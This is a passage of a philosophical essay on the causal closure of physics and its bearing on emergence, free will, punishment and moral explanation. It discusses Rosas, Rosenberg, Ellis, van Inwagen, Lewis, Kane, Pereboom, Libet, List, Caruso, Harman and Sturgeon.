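Most groupings do not have laws like this. If we put states 1 and 3 in one group and states 2 and 4 in the other, state 2 leads to the first group with chance 0.1 and state 4 does so with chance 0.2, so there is no single chance of moving from the second group to the first. Pairing 1 with 4 and 2 with 3 fails as well. Which groups people choose to talk about does not affect which groups have laws of their own.

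Now suppose that the system moves from state 2 to state 4 with chance 0.7 instead of 0.3, and stays in state 2 with chance 0.2 instead of 0.6. The chance that B comes next is still 0.3 from state 1 but is now 0.7 from state 2, so it depends on which state within A the system is in. If states 1 and 2 are equally likely at the start, the chance of B is 0.5. If the system then stays in A for a step, it was probably in state 1, and the chance of B at the next step falls to 0.42. An observer who saw only the groups would have to keep track of their history, and would still predict less well than someone who knew the state.

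In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) study this kind of independence in general. They call a higher level informationally closed if complete knowledge of the lower level would not improve predictions of the higher one, and causally closed if the higher level already captures every lower-level difference that affects its future. They prove that the two conditions are equivalent. The groups in the table meet both conditions because every state in a group has the same chance of leading to each group, a property mathematicians call strong lumpability.

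"Causal closure" here describes how one level relates to the level below, so it does not conflict with the causal closure of physics. In the table, both the states and the groups have complete laws. Rosas and colleagues compare such a higher level to software. When a computer runs the instruction c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on what individual electrons in the transistors are doing.

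Meeting the condition does not make a level important. Pure random noise in one part of a system counts as a closed level, because knowing the rest of the system doesn't help predict the noise. Rosas and colleagues deal with such cases by also comparing the computations at each level. The review *Emergence* (2025) finds it unclear how these kinds of closure relate to the idea that emergent properties are new. Researchers also use several other measures of emergence, and *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) points out that these can rank the same system differently.

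Biology and economics meet the condition only roughly and in favourable circumstances, since a meteorite or a war can upset their predictions. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) therefore requires only that a higher-level description remain predictive, within a stated tolerance, when most of the physical detail is left out. A description can meet this requirement whether or not physics is causally closed.

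### Rosenberg on purpose and meaning

The philosopher Alex Rosenberg thinks physics leaves much less room for other descriptions. In the National Humanities Center's *The Disenchanted Naturalist’s Guide to Reality* (2009), he writes that reality consists of fermions and bosons, the two families of elementary particles, and whatever they can combine to form, and that facts about them fix all the other facts. Physicists have not explained anything by its purpose since Newton, so Rosenberg concludes that there are no purposes in biology, human affairs or thought. Darwin showed that purposes seem to exist because blind variation and natural selection produce wings and eyes that look designed.

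Rosenberg extends this to meaning. He argues that the brain cannot store information in sentences, so nobody literally has beliefs or desires about anything. The philosopher Paul Grice had explained what people mean by their words in terms of their beliefs and desires about their listeners. If there are no beliefs and desires, Rosenberg reasons, words have no meaning either. He would class most history and biography as fiction, and he takes a similar view of morality.

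He starts from physicalism, a stronger claim than closure, but even physicalism does not rule out purposes. In a comment published with the essay, the philosopher Michael McKenna observes that no single part of his car can go fast, but the car can. Similarly, a person can have purposes although no particle has any. In the four-state example, the physical law is stated only in terms of the states, yet the state determines whether the system is in A or B. If physical facts determine all the facts, they could also determine what people want.

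The argument about the brain is a more serious threat to the existence of beliefs, but it relies on neuroscience, not closure. If it works, it refutes Fodor's view that beliefs are formulae in the brain, but not Dennett's view, on which people can believe that a brick is coming however their brains store the information. Rosenberg also says he trusts physics because of its record of explanation and prediction. Talk of beliefs and desires has a good record too, since people use it every day to predict what others will do.

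van Woudenberg (2020), in *Self Defeat Inconsistency and the Debunking of Science*, quotes a later passage in which Rosenberg says that beliefs and desires "have all the reality of phlogiston or epicycles". Phlogiston was a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, and they abandoned it when oxygen explained burning better. Neuroscientists have no comparable replacement for beliefs and desires. Someone who wants to know whether a friend will come to lunch on Thursday still does best to ask what the friend intends.

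Another objection is that Rosenberg's view is self-defeating. Michael Allen Gillespie, also commenting on the essay, jokes that it is difficult to respond to a text that by its own account cannot mean what he took it to mean. Rosenberg could reply that the brain stores information in some form other than sentences, and that his essay changes this information in its readers. But if that information can be right or wrong about the world, it is very much like a belief, and if it can't, it is hard to see how reading the essay could make anyone better informed.

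### Ellis on the rules of chess

In *Reality goes beyond physics*, the cosmologist George Ellis argues that non-physical things affect the physical world. His example is the rules of chess, which control how people move pieces all over the world, though the rules are not made of wood or steel and exert no force. He expects a reductionist to say that the rules are just brain states, and replies that they don't depend on any one person's brain. They would not disappear if Garry Kasparov died, and they also exist in books, lessons and computer programs. Ellis concludes that the rules are an abstract entity, the set of all their correct representations, and that this entity has physical effects.

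The effects he describes all come from physical representations of the rules, although he is right that the rules are not identical to anyone's brain state. If the International Chess Federation decided tonight to let queens jump like knights, a player in a remote village would keep to the old rule until a letter, a broadcast or a visitor brought the news. The abstract rules seem to be like the number seven, which has no physical effects, although written sevens and thoughts about seven have many.

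*Physics and the real world*, published in Physics Today, gives an earlier version of the example that is easier for a physicalist to accept. Ellis writes that his appreciation of the rules determines how the particles in his hand interact. That appreciation is a state of a person, so a non-reductive physicalist can say that it depends wholly on his brain and still helps to explain the move.

The biologist Jerry Coyne gives the usual reply in *George Ellis responds to my criticism of his argument for free will* (Why Evolution Is True, 2020). He argues that if the laws of physics produce the thoughts, then no separate higher level acts on the particles. This is a good reply to the claim that the rules of chess are an extra influence, but it doesn't make the rules useless as an explanation. Anyone who knows them can predict that a bishop will stay on squares of one colour for the whole game,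 whatever the pieces are made of and whoever is playing.

Ellis (2020), in *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts*, also argues that particle physics is not causally complete by itself. He thinks that each level, from particles to societies, has its own reliable laws, that no level has priority, and that only all the levels together are causally closed. In a computer, for example, the algorithm determines what the electrons do. In a crystal, the arrangement of the atoms affects how electrons move. He argues that nobody can derive this arrangement from the particle laws alone, because it lacks a symmetry that those laws have.

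But the arrangement of a crystal is physical, and so are the voltages that carry out an algorithm. The state of one transistor does not determine what its electrons will do, because the rest of the computer acts on them, but a complete physical state includes the rest of the computer. Carroll and Parola note that a solution to an equation need not have all the equation's symmetries. For instance, the laws for a magnet can treat several directions alike, although each actual magnet points in only one of them. Ellis's examples show that the laws do not determine what happens without a physical state to apply them to, which is compatible with closure.

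In *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain*, Ellis (2020) defends his general view against the physicist Carlo Rovelli, who thinks that the underlying physics determines what a brain does. Elsewhere, Ellis makes a related argument about Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that calculates the future from the position of every particle. He argues that new information reaches a brain every second, so a demon that knew only the state of a chess player's brain could not predict the player's next move. That is true, but a demon that also knew the physical state of the board, the opponent and everything else that could affect the game would not have this problem.

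Closure would be false if the particles in the player's hand did something that the complete physical state and the physical laws did not allow. Carroll and Parola say that a theory in which this happened would need new quantities that no physical state fixes, and that these would affect electrons only when matter is arranged in certain complex ways. They see no reason in present physics to expect such quantities. They also warn about "counterfeit" downward causation, in which a particle responds to the overall arrangement of matter around it. An observer might think a higher level was acting on the particle, although the physical state settled everything it did. Chess doesn't seem to require even this counterfeit kind, because ordinary signals between nerve cells can carry a player's knowledge of the rules to her hand.

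## Free will and responsibility, from 1975

A chess player's knowledge of the rules can affect her hand's movements through nerve signals, but that doesn't show that she could have made a different move. *The Five Marks of the Mental* (Pernu, 2017) lists free will and consciousness as separate items among five features of the mind that seem to conflict with the physical picture of the world.

Physics seems to threaten free will in two ways. First, if determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, so apparently nobody can do anything except what they actually do. Second, if physical causes already produce every movement, a person's decisions seem to play no part in producing it. Closure does not imply determinism, so by itself it raises only the second threat.

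Boussinesq and others who tried to fit the will into nineteenth-century mechanics hoped that physics left some outcomes open for a mind to settle. Even if physics is closed, a decision can move an arm as long as it is a brain state, or perhaps as long as it makes a difference in List and Menzies's sense. The replies to Kim's exclusion argument are therefore also replies to the second threat. They do not help with determinism, because a decision could move the arm even if the person could not have made a different one.

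### The consequence argument

Van Inwagen's *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (1975) gives the best-known argument that determinism rules out free will. He imagines a judge who can save a criminal from execution by raising his hand at a certain moment. The judge thinks it over calmly, under no pressure, and keeps his hand down.

Van Inwagen defines determinism as the claim that a complete description of the physical world at one moment, together with the laws of physics, entails the description at any other moment. He excludes laws about the voluntary behaviour of rational agents and leaves open whether a determinism based on such laws would allow free will. His determinism is therefore a strong form of closure, in which physics fixes what happens and not just how likely each outcome is.

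In the argument below, the Past is a true and complete description of the world at some moment before the judge's birth. The Present is the same kind of description for the moment when he keeps his hand down, and the Laws are all the laws of physics.

1. If determinism is true, the Past and the Laws together entail the Present.
2. If the judge had raised his hand, the Present would have been false.
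3. If that is so, and the judge could have raised his hand, then he could have made the Present false.
4. If he could have made the Present false, and the Past and the Laws entail it, then he could have made the combination of the Past and the Laws false.
5. If he could have made that combination false, he could have made the Laws false.
6. He could not have made the Laws false.
7. So if determinism is true, he could not have raised his hand.

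The fifth step relies on the fact that nobody can change what happened before they were born. Van Inwagen's example is the statement that the Spanish Armada was defeated in 1588 and that he never visits Alaska. He can make the statement false only by going to Alaska.

To support the sixth step, van Inwagen imagines a physicist who could build a machine that makes protons travel at twice the speed of light. The machine is too expensive, so she never builds it, and nothing ever travels faster than light. But this would not be a law, because she could have built the machine. He concludes that a statement is not a law if anyone is able to make it false. The argument doesn't depend on the details of the judge's case, so it would apply to anything anyone has ever refrained from doing.

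In 1983 van Inwagen gave another version, which uses a rule of inference: if nobody has a choice about one fact, and nobody has a choice about whether that fact leads to another, then nobody has a choice about the other fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* describes a counterexample that Thomas McKay and David Johnson published in 1996. Suppose that nobody tossed a fair coin, though someone could have. Nobody had a choice about the fact that it did not land heads, because tossing it would not have guaranteed heads. The same is true of tails. Van Inwagen's rule then implies that nobody had a choice about the coin landing neither heads nor tails, but someone could have changed that by tossing it.

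Van Inwagen accepted that the rule is invalid. The usual repair is to say that nobody could have done anything after which the past or the laws *might* have been different. Gustafsson, in *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism*, points out that this requires stronger premises, and offers a version that keeps the original wording for one of them. The coin example is a problem for the rule, but it does little to help the judge, who has no obvious way of affecting the past or the laws, even by luck.

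### Lewis and Frankfurt reply

Compatibilists hold that people can have free will even if determinism is true. David Lewis, a compatibilist, replied to van Inwagen in 1981. He agreed that if the judge had raised his hand, some actual law would have failed, because the same past would have led to a different present. A small event contrary to our laws would have happened shortly beforehand, perhaps in the judge's brain. But raising the hand would neither have been that event nor have caused it.

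Lewis therefore distinguished two abilities. The judge has the weaker one if he is able to do something such that, if he did it, a law would have failed. He has the stronger one only if his own act would break a law or cause something that does, as the physicist's machine would. Lewis thought only the stronger ability is incredible. He rejected step 6 if the argument is about the weaker ability, and step 5 if it is about the stronger. Šuster, in *Arguing about Free Will*, calls this distinction the core of what is now the main compatibilist response.

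The reply shows that a compatibilist need not believe that a judge can work miracles. It is still odd to say that someone has an ability he would use only if the laws were slightly different. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people naturally think they can do only what the past and the laws allow. Beebee (2018), in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, defends Lewis against van Inwagen but argues that Lewis, given his own view of what laws are, cannot rule out that people have the stronger ability as well. She thinks he needs an account of abilities based on what a person would do in certain conditions.

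On the simplest account of this kind, a person can do whatever she would do if she chose to. By this test the judge could have raised his hand. But a man terrified of spiders might also pass the test for picking one up, because he would do it if he chose to, even though his terror makes him unable to choose it. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021), in *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of 'Can'*, try to meet such objections by requiring that free actions fit the agent's personality. Lewis himself left an outline of another account, which Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle explain. On this account, a person is able to do something when no obstacle would robustly prevent it. A locked door is clearly an obstacle to leaving a room, but an incompatibilist will say that the past and the laws of nature are obstacles too, since together they always prevent what does not happen.

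In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Harry Frankfurt (1969) had already attacked the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. In his example, Black wants Jones to do something and is an excellent judge of what Jones is about to decide. If Jones were about to decide against it, Black would step in with a threat, a potion or direct interference with Jones's brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems as responsible as he would have been without Black, since Black played no part in what happened.

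To know whether to intervene, Black needs a sign of what Jones will choose. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch when he is about to choose one of the options. Uzquiano's *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes the objection that Jones keeps a "flicker of freedom" because he could at least have shown a different sign. It is hard to see how the power to twitch could make Jones responsible. David Widerker raised a more difficult problem in 1995. If the sign guarantees the decision, then the decision was already determined when Black read the sign, and an incompatibilist will not agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided otherwise after Black read it.

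Even if Frankfurt's example works, incompatibilists can give up the principle he attacks and argue instead that responsibility requires a person to be the ultimate source of the act. They can point out that Black never intervenes in the example, whereas under determinism the past and the laws of nature produce what people do.

### Free choices and chance

Robert Kane took this approach. He was a libertarian, which in this debate means he thought that people have free will and that it is incompatible with determinism. In *Free Will and the Dialectic of Selfhood*, Kane (2009) gives the example of a young man on trial for a fatal robbery. As the court hears about the neglect and abuse in his childhood, people begin to blame his parents as well, but they still wonder whether he had any part in becoming what he is.

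Kane holds that a person is ultimately responsible for an act only if they are partly responsible for anything that was a sufficient reason for it. If the young man's character was sufficient for the robbery, he must have helped to form that character by earlier acts. If his character then was sufficient for those acts, he must have helped to form that too. The series would never end unless some of these acts had no sufficient cause. Kane calls such acts self-forming actions.

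In an example Kane often used, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She is torn between stopping to help and protecting her career. Kane supposed that two networks of nerve cells compete in her brain, one for each set of reasons, and that the conflict makes the outcome sensitive to tiny chance events. He rejected souls and other "extra factors", so his view is consistent with closure. On his account, the physical state of her brain fixes the probability of each choice, and her reasons for each option are patterns in it.

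The main objection to Kane's view is that it makes the decision a matter of luck. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* sets it out, if there was a real chance of either choice, then there is a possible world exactly like ours until the moment of decision in which she decides the other way. Suppose she stops to help in our world and walks on in the other. Her character, reasons and efforts are the same in both worlds up to that moment, so nothing about her explains the difference.

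Kane replied that chance does not always remove responsibility. If an angry man brings his arm down on a glass table, and chance events in the glass settle whether it breaks, he is still to blame when it does, because he was trying to break it and succeeded. On Kane's account, the businesswoman is trying to do both things, so she succeeds at something she was trying to do whichever way the conflict goes. This explains why the choice is hers and not an accident like a muscle spasm. But the man made only one effort, so nobody needs to explain why that effort won, whereas the businesswoman's two efforts do not settle which of them prevails.

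Alfred Mele described a way to move the chance to an earlier stage. Chance could settle which considerations come to mind while a person deliberates, and her judgement could then determine what she does. That protects her control at the moment of decision. However, her character and the considerations that happened to occur to her would together determine her choice, and most incompatibilists would object to that as well.

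### Agents as causes

Other libertarians think the missing factor is the agent. They say that when Joe throws a rock at a window, his choice causes his arm to move, and Joe himself causes the choice. Because Joe is a person, not an event, they think nothing needs to cause him to cause the choice. Philosophers call this agent causation. Critics ask what it means for a person to cause something if no event or change in the person causes it.

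The philosopher Derk Pereboom accepts that agent causation makes sense and that it might supply the control Kane's view lacks. According to *Precis of Derk Perebooms Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, he rejects it because it cannot fit our best physical theories. If physics is deterministic, the conflict is obvious, since an agent who made a real difference would have to break the laws. Pereboom argues that agent causation also conflicts with physics if the laws are probabilistic.

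Suppose that physics gives a certain choice a chance of 0.3 when a person's brain and surroundings are in a certain state. In 10,000 such cases, physics predicts about 3,000 choices of this kind, with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 46

An agent who raises the chance only slightly, to 0.32, will make about 3,200 such choices. That is more than four standard deviations above the expected number, an excess that would occur by luck less than once in 100,000 such series. Observers could therefore detect the departure from the physical statistics in a long enough record of decisions, but not in a single one.

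If the statistics hold, the agents must make this choice close to 3,000 times. Agents who choose freely for their own reasons might make it 1,000 times or 6,000 times. The figure of 0.3 comes from the physics of particles and forces, not from anyone's reasons. Pereboom says it would be too wild a coincidence to believe if free choices across the whole of human life always matched such figures.

The problem remains even if the chances change from one occasion to the next, partly because of what the person has already done, as surely happens in real brains. If the physical chance is 0.2 in half of the 10,000 cases and 0.4 in the rest, physics still predicts 3,000 choices, with a standard deviation of about 45.

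A better reply, which draws on work by Randolph Clarke, includes the agent in the laws of nature. On this view, it is a law that when a person makes a free choice, the person and certain brain events jointly cause it. The chance of 0.3 already includes the agent's contribution, so it is no coincidence that free choices match the statistics. *Taming Pereboom's Wild Coincidences* (2023) also argues that Pereboom's conclusion holds for deterministic laws but fails for statistical ones.

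If researchers obtained the figure of 0.3 by counting people's choices, the choices will naturally agree with it. If they could calculate it from laws tested on flasks and magnets, where no agents are at work, the agreement would still need an explanation. Clarke's view also gives agents a limited role, because an agent settles each choice but never makes a choice more common than the physical state already made it. On this view, kind people help more often than cruel ones because of differences in their brains, not because of free will.

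A libertarian can instead accept that the statistics fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Stewart Goetz among those who think free choices need no cause. Goetz is also a dualist, and on his view physics is not closed. He holds that a soul makes an undetermined choice for a purpose, and that the choice then causes the first nerve events that lead to movement. If someone chooses to type in order to finish an essay, that purpose explains the choice, and the choice explains why the fingers move.

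Goetz argues that science does not require closure. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield moved patients' limbs by stimulating their brains with an electrode. To know that the electrode caused the movement, he had to assume that no soul was interfering with those brain cells during the procedure. He did not have to assume that souls never act on brains, and he believed in souls himself. Goetz adds that scientists describe a particle by what it would do if something pushed it, and this description does not require the push to be physical.

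Goetz also has a coincidence argument. If the first nerve cells fired at random, it would be a miracle that people's fingers so regularly make the movements they choose. This is a good argument against random firing, but an identity theorist can also explain the regularity. If the choice is a brain state, that state makes the right cells fire. Goetz is right that no single experiment has to assume closure everywhere. The case for closure rests on how often physical causes have proved sufficient. If his view is correct, they will prove insufficient when someone records a free decision in enough detail.

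### Libet's clock

Many people believe that an experiment published by Benjamin Libet and colleagues in 1983 showed free will to be an illusion. Volunteers watched a spot of light circle a clock face once every 2.56 seconds, and flexed a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it. Afterwards they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity, and electrodes on the arm recorded when the muscle became active.

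Earlier researchers had found that a slow change in voltage, the readiness potential, comes before voluntary movements. It is too faint to see in a single recording, so Libet averaged about 40 movements, lining them up by when the muscle became active. When volunteers had not planned ahead, the average began to change about 550 milliseconds before the movement. They reported feeling the urge to move about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet concluded that the brain begins to prepare an act about a third of a second before the person is aware of wanting to do it. He thought that people could still veto the movement in the time that remained.

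In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene offered a different explanation of the readiness potential. They modelled the activity x that leads to a movement by an equation of the form

dx = (I − kx) dt + noise

A weak, steady input I raises the activity x, some of which leaks away at a rate that depends on k. Without noise, x would settle at I/k, just below the threshold for movement. With noise, x fluctuates until it happens to cross the threshold, and then the person moves. Researchers who average the recordings leading up to each crossing will always find a rise towards the end, because they have selected the moments when x was about to cross. On this model, the early part of the rise is therefore not a decision, and the brain commits to moving only shortly before the movement, close to the time when people say they felt the urge.

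Schurger and colleagues tested the model by sometimes interrupting volunteers with a click, the signal to move at once. If activity drifts up and down by chance, people should respond fastest when the click comes while activity is already near the threshold. The fastest responses did follow a slow change in voltage like the readiness potential, although nobody could have been preparing for an unexpected click.

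Later experiments also raised doubts about how far Libet's result applies. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues asked volunteers to choose between charities. In some rounds the choice affected which charity would receive 1,000 dollars, and in others both would receive the same amount either way. The readiness potential appeared before the choices that made no difference but was absent or much weaker before those that mattered. Rome (2025), in *Do We Have Free Will?*, reports that even Robert Sapolsky, a neuroscientist who denies free will, concludes from this research only that some measures of brain activity predict behaviour moderately well in fairly artificial conditions.

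None of these experiments tests closure. Libet compared an average voltage with a reported time, and did not check whether physical causes were sufficient for either. If urges are brain states, a physicalist would expect other brain activity to come before them. A dualist could say that the soul starts the readiness potential or, like Libet, that the mind acts later by stopping the movement. The noise in Schurger's model does not support libertarians either, because it represents whatever activity the model leaves out, which could be deterministic.

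### Alternatives at the level of agency

Christian List has argued, most fully in *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019), that people can have real alternatives even if physics is deterministic. He relies on the idea that many physical states correspond to one higher-level state. Suppose a woman is choosing between tea and coffee. Her beliefs, desires and situation are compatible with two physical states of her brain, which differ only in details that psychology ignores. Under deterministic physical laws, one state leads to tea and the other to coffee. A complete psychological description of her is then compatible with either choice.

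List thinks that words such as "choose" and "can" belong to the psychological description. Physics has no concept of an agent, so we should ask whether she could have chosen coffee given her psychological state, not given the exact positions of her particles. Given her psychological state, she could have. On this view, the Past in van Inwagen's argument would have to be a description of people and their circumstances, and such a description does not entail what the judge does. For free will, List also requires that a person has intentions that make a difference to what happens.

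Critics reply that the woman is already in one of the two physical states. If it is the one that leads to tea, nothing she could do would put her in the other. A coin toss is open in much the same way, since the words "someone tossed a coin" do not settle how it lands, though its exact speed and spin may. List can answer that a coin has no intentions and so fails one of his other conditions. This explains why coins are not free, but it does not explain why this kind of openness should matter more in a person. Nadine Elzein and Tuomas Pernu argued in 2017 that views like List's do not resolve the dispute between compatibilists and their opponents.

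The luck objection also arises again here. If a complete psychological description of the woman leaves both drinks open, nothing about her as an agent explains why she had tea. List has shown that it can be true, in an ordinary sense, that she could have had coffee. An incompatibilist can accept this and still hold that she is to blame only if the complete past and the laws left her another option.

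### Sapolsky against Mitchell

In 2023, two neuroscientists published books with opposite conclusions about free will. In *Determined*, Sapolsky argues that every act is caused by brain activity a moment before, which is itself caused by hormones, upbringing, genes and culture, and that no gap in this series leaves room for freedom. He thinks quantum events are unlikely to affect whole brains, and that if they did, they would make behaviour random rather than free.

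At the start of the book he describes a graduation ceremony and a man at the edge of it collecting the rubbish. If the man and a graduate had swapped genes, childhoods and opportunities, they would have swapped places too. The lawyer Clarence Darrow used similar reasoning in 1924 to save two wealthy young murderers from execution. "He was not his own father; he was not his own mother," Darrow said of one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that people do make themselves in the way they make gardens and dinners, which nobody makes from nothing either, whether or not determinism is true.

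Kevin Mitchell argues in *Free Agents* that physics leaves the future partly open and that living things have evolved ways to control what happens. Even a bacterium combines signals from its surroundings and swims towards food. In animals with brains, patterns of nerve activity stand for things in the world, and different patterns with the same meaning have the same effect. Mitchell concludes that meaning guides behaviour, and that the whole animal acts, not just its parts. Noise in the brain helps by producing new options, and the animal selects among them according to its goals.

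Mitchell gives a better description of what a brain does, since a list of earlier causes does not explain how an animal compares options. But his view does not clearly conflict with closure, because the way an animal's nerve cells connect is part of its physical state. If that state fixes the probability of each action, Mitchell's animals have the kind of control that compatibilists describe, with some randomness added. If an animal's goals change those probabilities, the probabilities given by physics are wrong, and Mitchell needs the kind of evidence that Goetz needs. Sapolsky relies on biology but also assumes that people are responsible only if they control the causes that made them what they are. No brain recording could establish that assumption.

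### Blame and punishment

Gregg Caruso, whose book *How to Live Well Without Free Will* came out in 2026, thinks that people lack free will whether or not physics is deterministic. In an interview about the book, *Gregg Caruso on Living Well Without Free Will*, Carroll (2026) remarks that determinism and free will are completely different questions, and that Caruso understands this. Caruso does not deny that people make choices, and he argues that love and friendship would survive without belief in free will.

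Caruso defines free will as the control a person would need to deserve blame or punishment simply for having done wrong, regardless of any good it would do. Philosophers call this kind of deserving basic desert. Sapolsky's kind of argument suggests that determinism rules out such control, and the luck objection suggests that chance does not restore it. Pereboom, who defends a similar view, adds an argument from manipulation. He argues that if scientists had secretly designed a man's brain so that he would commit a murder, the man would not deserve to suffer for it. Pereboom sees no relevant difference between those scientists and natural causes that are equally outside the man's control.

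If nobody has basic desert, the state cannot justify prison by saying that criminals deserve to suffer. Caruso still wants laws and courts. Building on a proposal by Pereboom, he compares dangerous offenders to people with a serious infectious disease, whom a government may quarantine even though they are not to blame. He argues that the state should restrict offenders no more than safety requires, treat them well and release them when the danger has passed. He also wants it to put more effort into the causes of crime, such as poverty and untreated mental illness, just as public health officials try to prevent epidemics.

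One objection is that this reasoning might allow the state to lock up people who have done nothing wrong but seem dangerous. Caruso can reply that predictions of violence are poor. Suppose that one person in 1,000 will commit a serious attack, and that a test is right 90 per cent of the time about both dangerous and harmless people. Among 100,000 people, it would correctly flag 90 attackers and wrongly flag 9,990 others, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the people flagged would be dangerous. This is a strong practical reason against such a policy, but a much better test would weaken it. Someone who believes in desert can oppose the policy however accurate the test is, because a person who has done nothing wrong does not deserve to lose their freedom.

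Saul Smilansky raised a different problem in 2011, arguing that if offenders deserve no hardship, the state owes them compensation for locking them up, and prisons should be as pleasant as good hotels. Such prisons would be expensive and deter few people. Caruso can answer that a government owes people in quarantine decent treatment, not luxury. But if a prisoner is no more to blame than a patient in quarantine, it is hard to say where decent treatment ends and luxury begins.

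Compatibilists usually agree with Caruso that making people suffer for its own sake is wrong. Dennett did so in *Just Deserts* (2021), his debate with Caruso, but he kept the idea of desert. A football player who fouls an opponent deserves the penalty because he knew the rules, was able to follow them and has benefited from a game in which others follow them. Similarly, Dennett thought, a society is better for everyone if it holds competent adults to its laws, and people who break those laws deserve the penalties. On his view, people can be responsible if they can understand reasons and act on them, even though they are not the ultimate source of that ability. A compatibilist can also reply to the argument from manipulation that the scientists in the example control the murderer and use him for their own purposes, whereas genes and upbringing have no purposes. This reply is less convincing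 if the scientists' machine produces the same brain by accident.

Carroll thinks that he and Caruso disagree more about words than about substance, and they may well support many of the same prison reforms. But Caruso and a compatibilist would describe some cases differently. In 2000 a schoolteacher in Virginia began to make sexual advances towards a child, with no history of such behaviour. Doctors found a large tumour pressing on the front of his brain, and his urges disappeared when they removed it. The urges returned when the tumour regrew and disappeared again after a second operation. He had known that what he was doing was wrong but said he could not stop himself. For a compatibilist, the tumour excuses him if it took away his ability to act on what he knew. Most offenders have no such excuse, although their acts have physical causes too. For Caruso, finding the tumour lets doctors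 prevent further harm, but the teacher is no less deserving of punishment than other offenders, because none of them deserves it.

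## Moral facts and moral status, from 1977

Caruso and the compatibilists disagree about whether offenders deserve punishment, but both think it is wrong to make people suffer for no good reason. If that is a fact, it is hard to explain how anyone could have discovered it, because the brain events behind a moral belief are physical and, if physics is closed, have sufficient physical causes.

### Harman's cat and Harman's proton

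Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, asks whether people can test moral principles as scientists test theories. In one sense they can. For example, one principle is that it is always better to have five people alive and one dead than the reverse. It gives the right answer for a doctor who can save either five accident victims or a sixth who is much worse hurt. But it also implies that the doctor should kill a healthy patient and share his organs among five dying patients. Surely that would be wrong, so the principle fails the test.

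This test compares a principle with people's reactions to imagined cases. Harman thinks physicists can do more. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of charged particles visible, and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of this thought includes a proton that made the trail, which reflected light into the physicist's eye.

Suppose that someone turns a corner, sees children setting fire to a cat, and immediately thinks that this is wrong. To explain the thought, we need to mention the children, the petrol, the cat and the observer's moral upbringing, but we don't seem to need to assume that burning the cat really is wrong. Harman says that even if the children burned the cat because it was wrong, their belief that it was wrong would explain what they did, and that belief could be false.

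Closure supports Harman's argument, though he does not appeal to it. If light, nerves and past learning were enough to cause the observer's thought, wrongness could have contributed to it only by being one of those causes or by depending on them closely enough to share their effects.

According to Schechter's *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, Harman's challenge relies on a general principle about evidence. If we have good reason to think that a property plays no part in the best explanation of our evidence, and the evidence itself doesn't entail that anything has the property, we lose any justification we had for believing in it.

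### Sturgeon's reply

Nicholas Sturgeon answered in *Moral explanations* (1985) that moral facts often explain what happens. His test, as set out in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009), is that if a fact is irrelevant to an event, the event would have happened even without that fact. Sturgeon argued that Hitler would never have ordered the murder of the Jews if he had not been morally depraved, and that the movement against slavery would have grown more slowly if slavery had been less bad. He also argued that if the children had not been acting wrongly, they would not have been burning a cat for fun, so the observer would not have condemned them.

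The test does not always favour moral facts. Someone who hates children and assumes they are always misbehaving would have condemned them even if they had done nothing wrong, so the wrongness does not explain that person's judgement.

Harman could instead ask whether the observer would still think the act wrong if everything non-moral stayed the same, including the fire and the cat's pain, and only the wrongness were missing. The observer surely would. Sturgeon agrees, but he says that protons fail this test too. If vapour trails did not in fact indicate protons, a physicist who believed they did would still think she had seen one.

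The two cases are less alike than Sturgeon suggests. If a proton did not make the trail, something else did, and physicists can look for it, for example by checking how the trail bends in a magnetic field. If we remove the wrongness, nothing has to replace it, because the remaining facts already explain the observer's thought.

Schechter suggests that Hitler's racism, paranoia and megalomania explain his orders, and that the suffering slavery caused explains the opposition to it. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) attributes to Sturgeon the view that these traits are what made Hitler bad, so anyone who mentions them is already mentioning his badness. Whether that answer works depends on how closely moral properties are related to natural ones, and Kim's exclusion argument raises the same issue about thirst and the brain.

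### Excluding injustice

Baysan (2024), in *Arguing About Moral Causation*, applies the exclusion argument to the British Post Office scandal. Over two decades, the Post Office fined and prosecuted hundreds of branch managers for theft and fraud because faulty software had produced false accounts. Many lost their homes and some went to prison. When the story became widely known, there was public outrage. It seems natural to say that the injustice caused the outrage, but one can argue as follows:

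1. The injustice caused the outrage.
2. Every event in the natural world that has a cause has a sufficient natural cause at the same time.
3. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it at that time, unless the two overdetermine it.
4. Moral and natural causes do not routinely overdetermine their effects.
5. So the injustice was something natural.

Sturgeon's case for naturalism, the view that moral properties are natural properties, suggests an argument like this. "Natural" here covers the properties that psychologists and historians study, as well as those in physics. Baysan objects that the third step would also count against Sturgeon's view. If sufficient physical causes exclude all causes distinct from them, they exclude injustice too, unless injustice is itself a physical property, which Baysan finds very implausible.

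Sturgeon could escape by rejecting the third step, and Bennett's test gives him a reason to do so. If the natural facts about the prosecutions guarantee that they were unjust, those facts could not have occurred without the injustice, so the two are not like separate bullets. But the argument needs the third step to show that the injustice was natural.

Closure is therefore less useful against non-natural moral causes than against a non-physical thirst. A property dualist allows that the brain activity could have occurred without the thirst. But most people who believe in non-natural moral facts think the same prosecutions could not possibly have been just, so Bennett's test does not count their view as overdetermination either.

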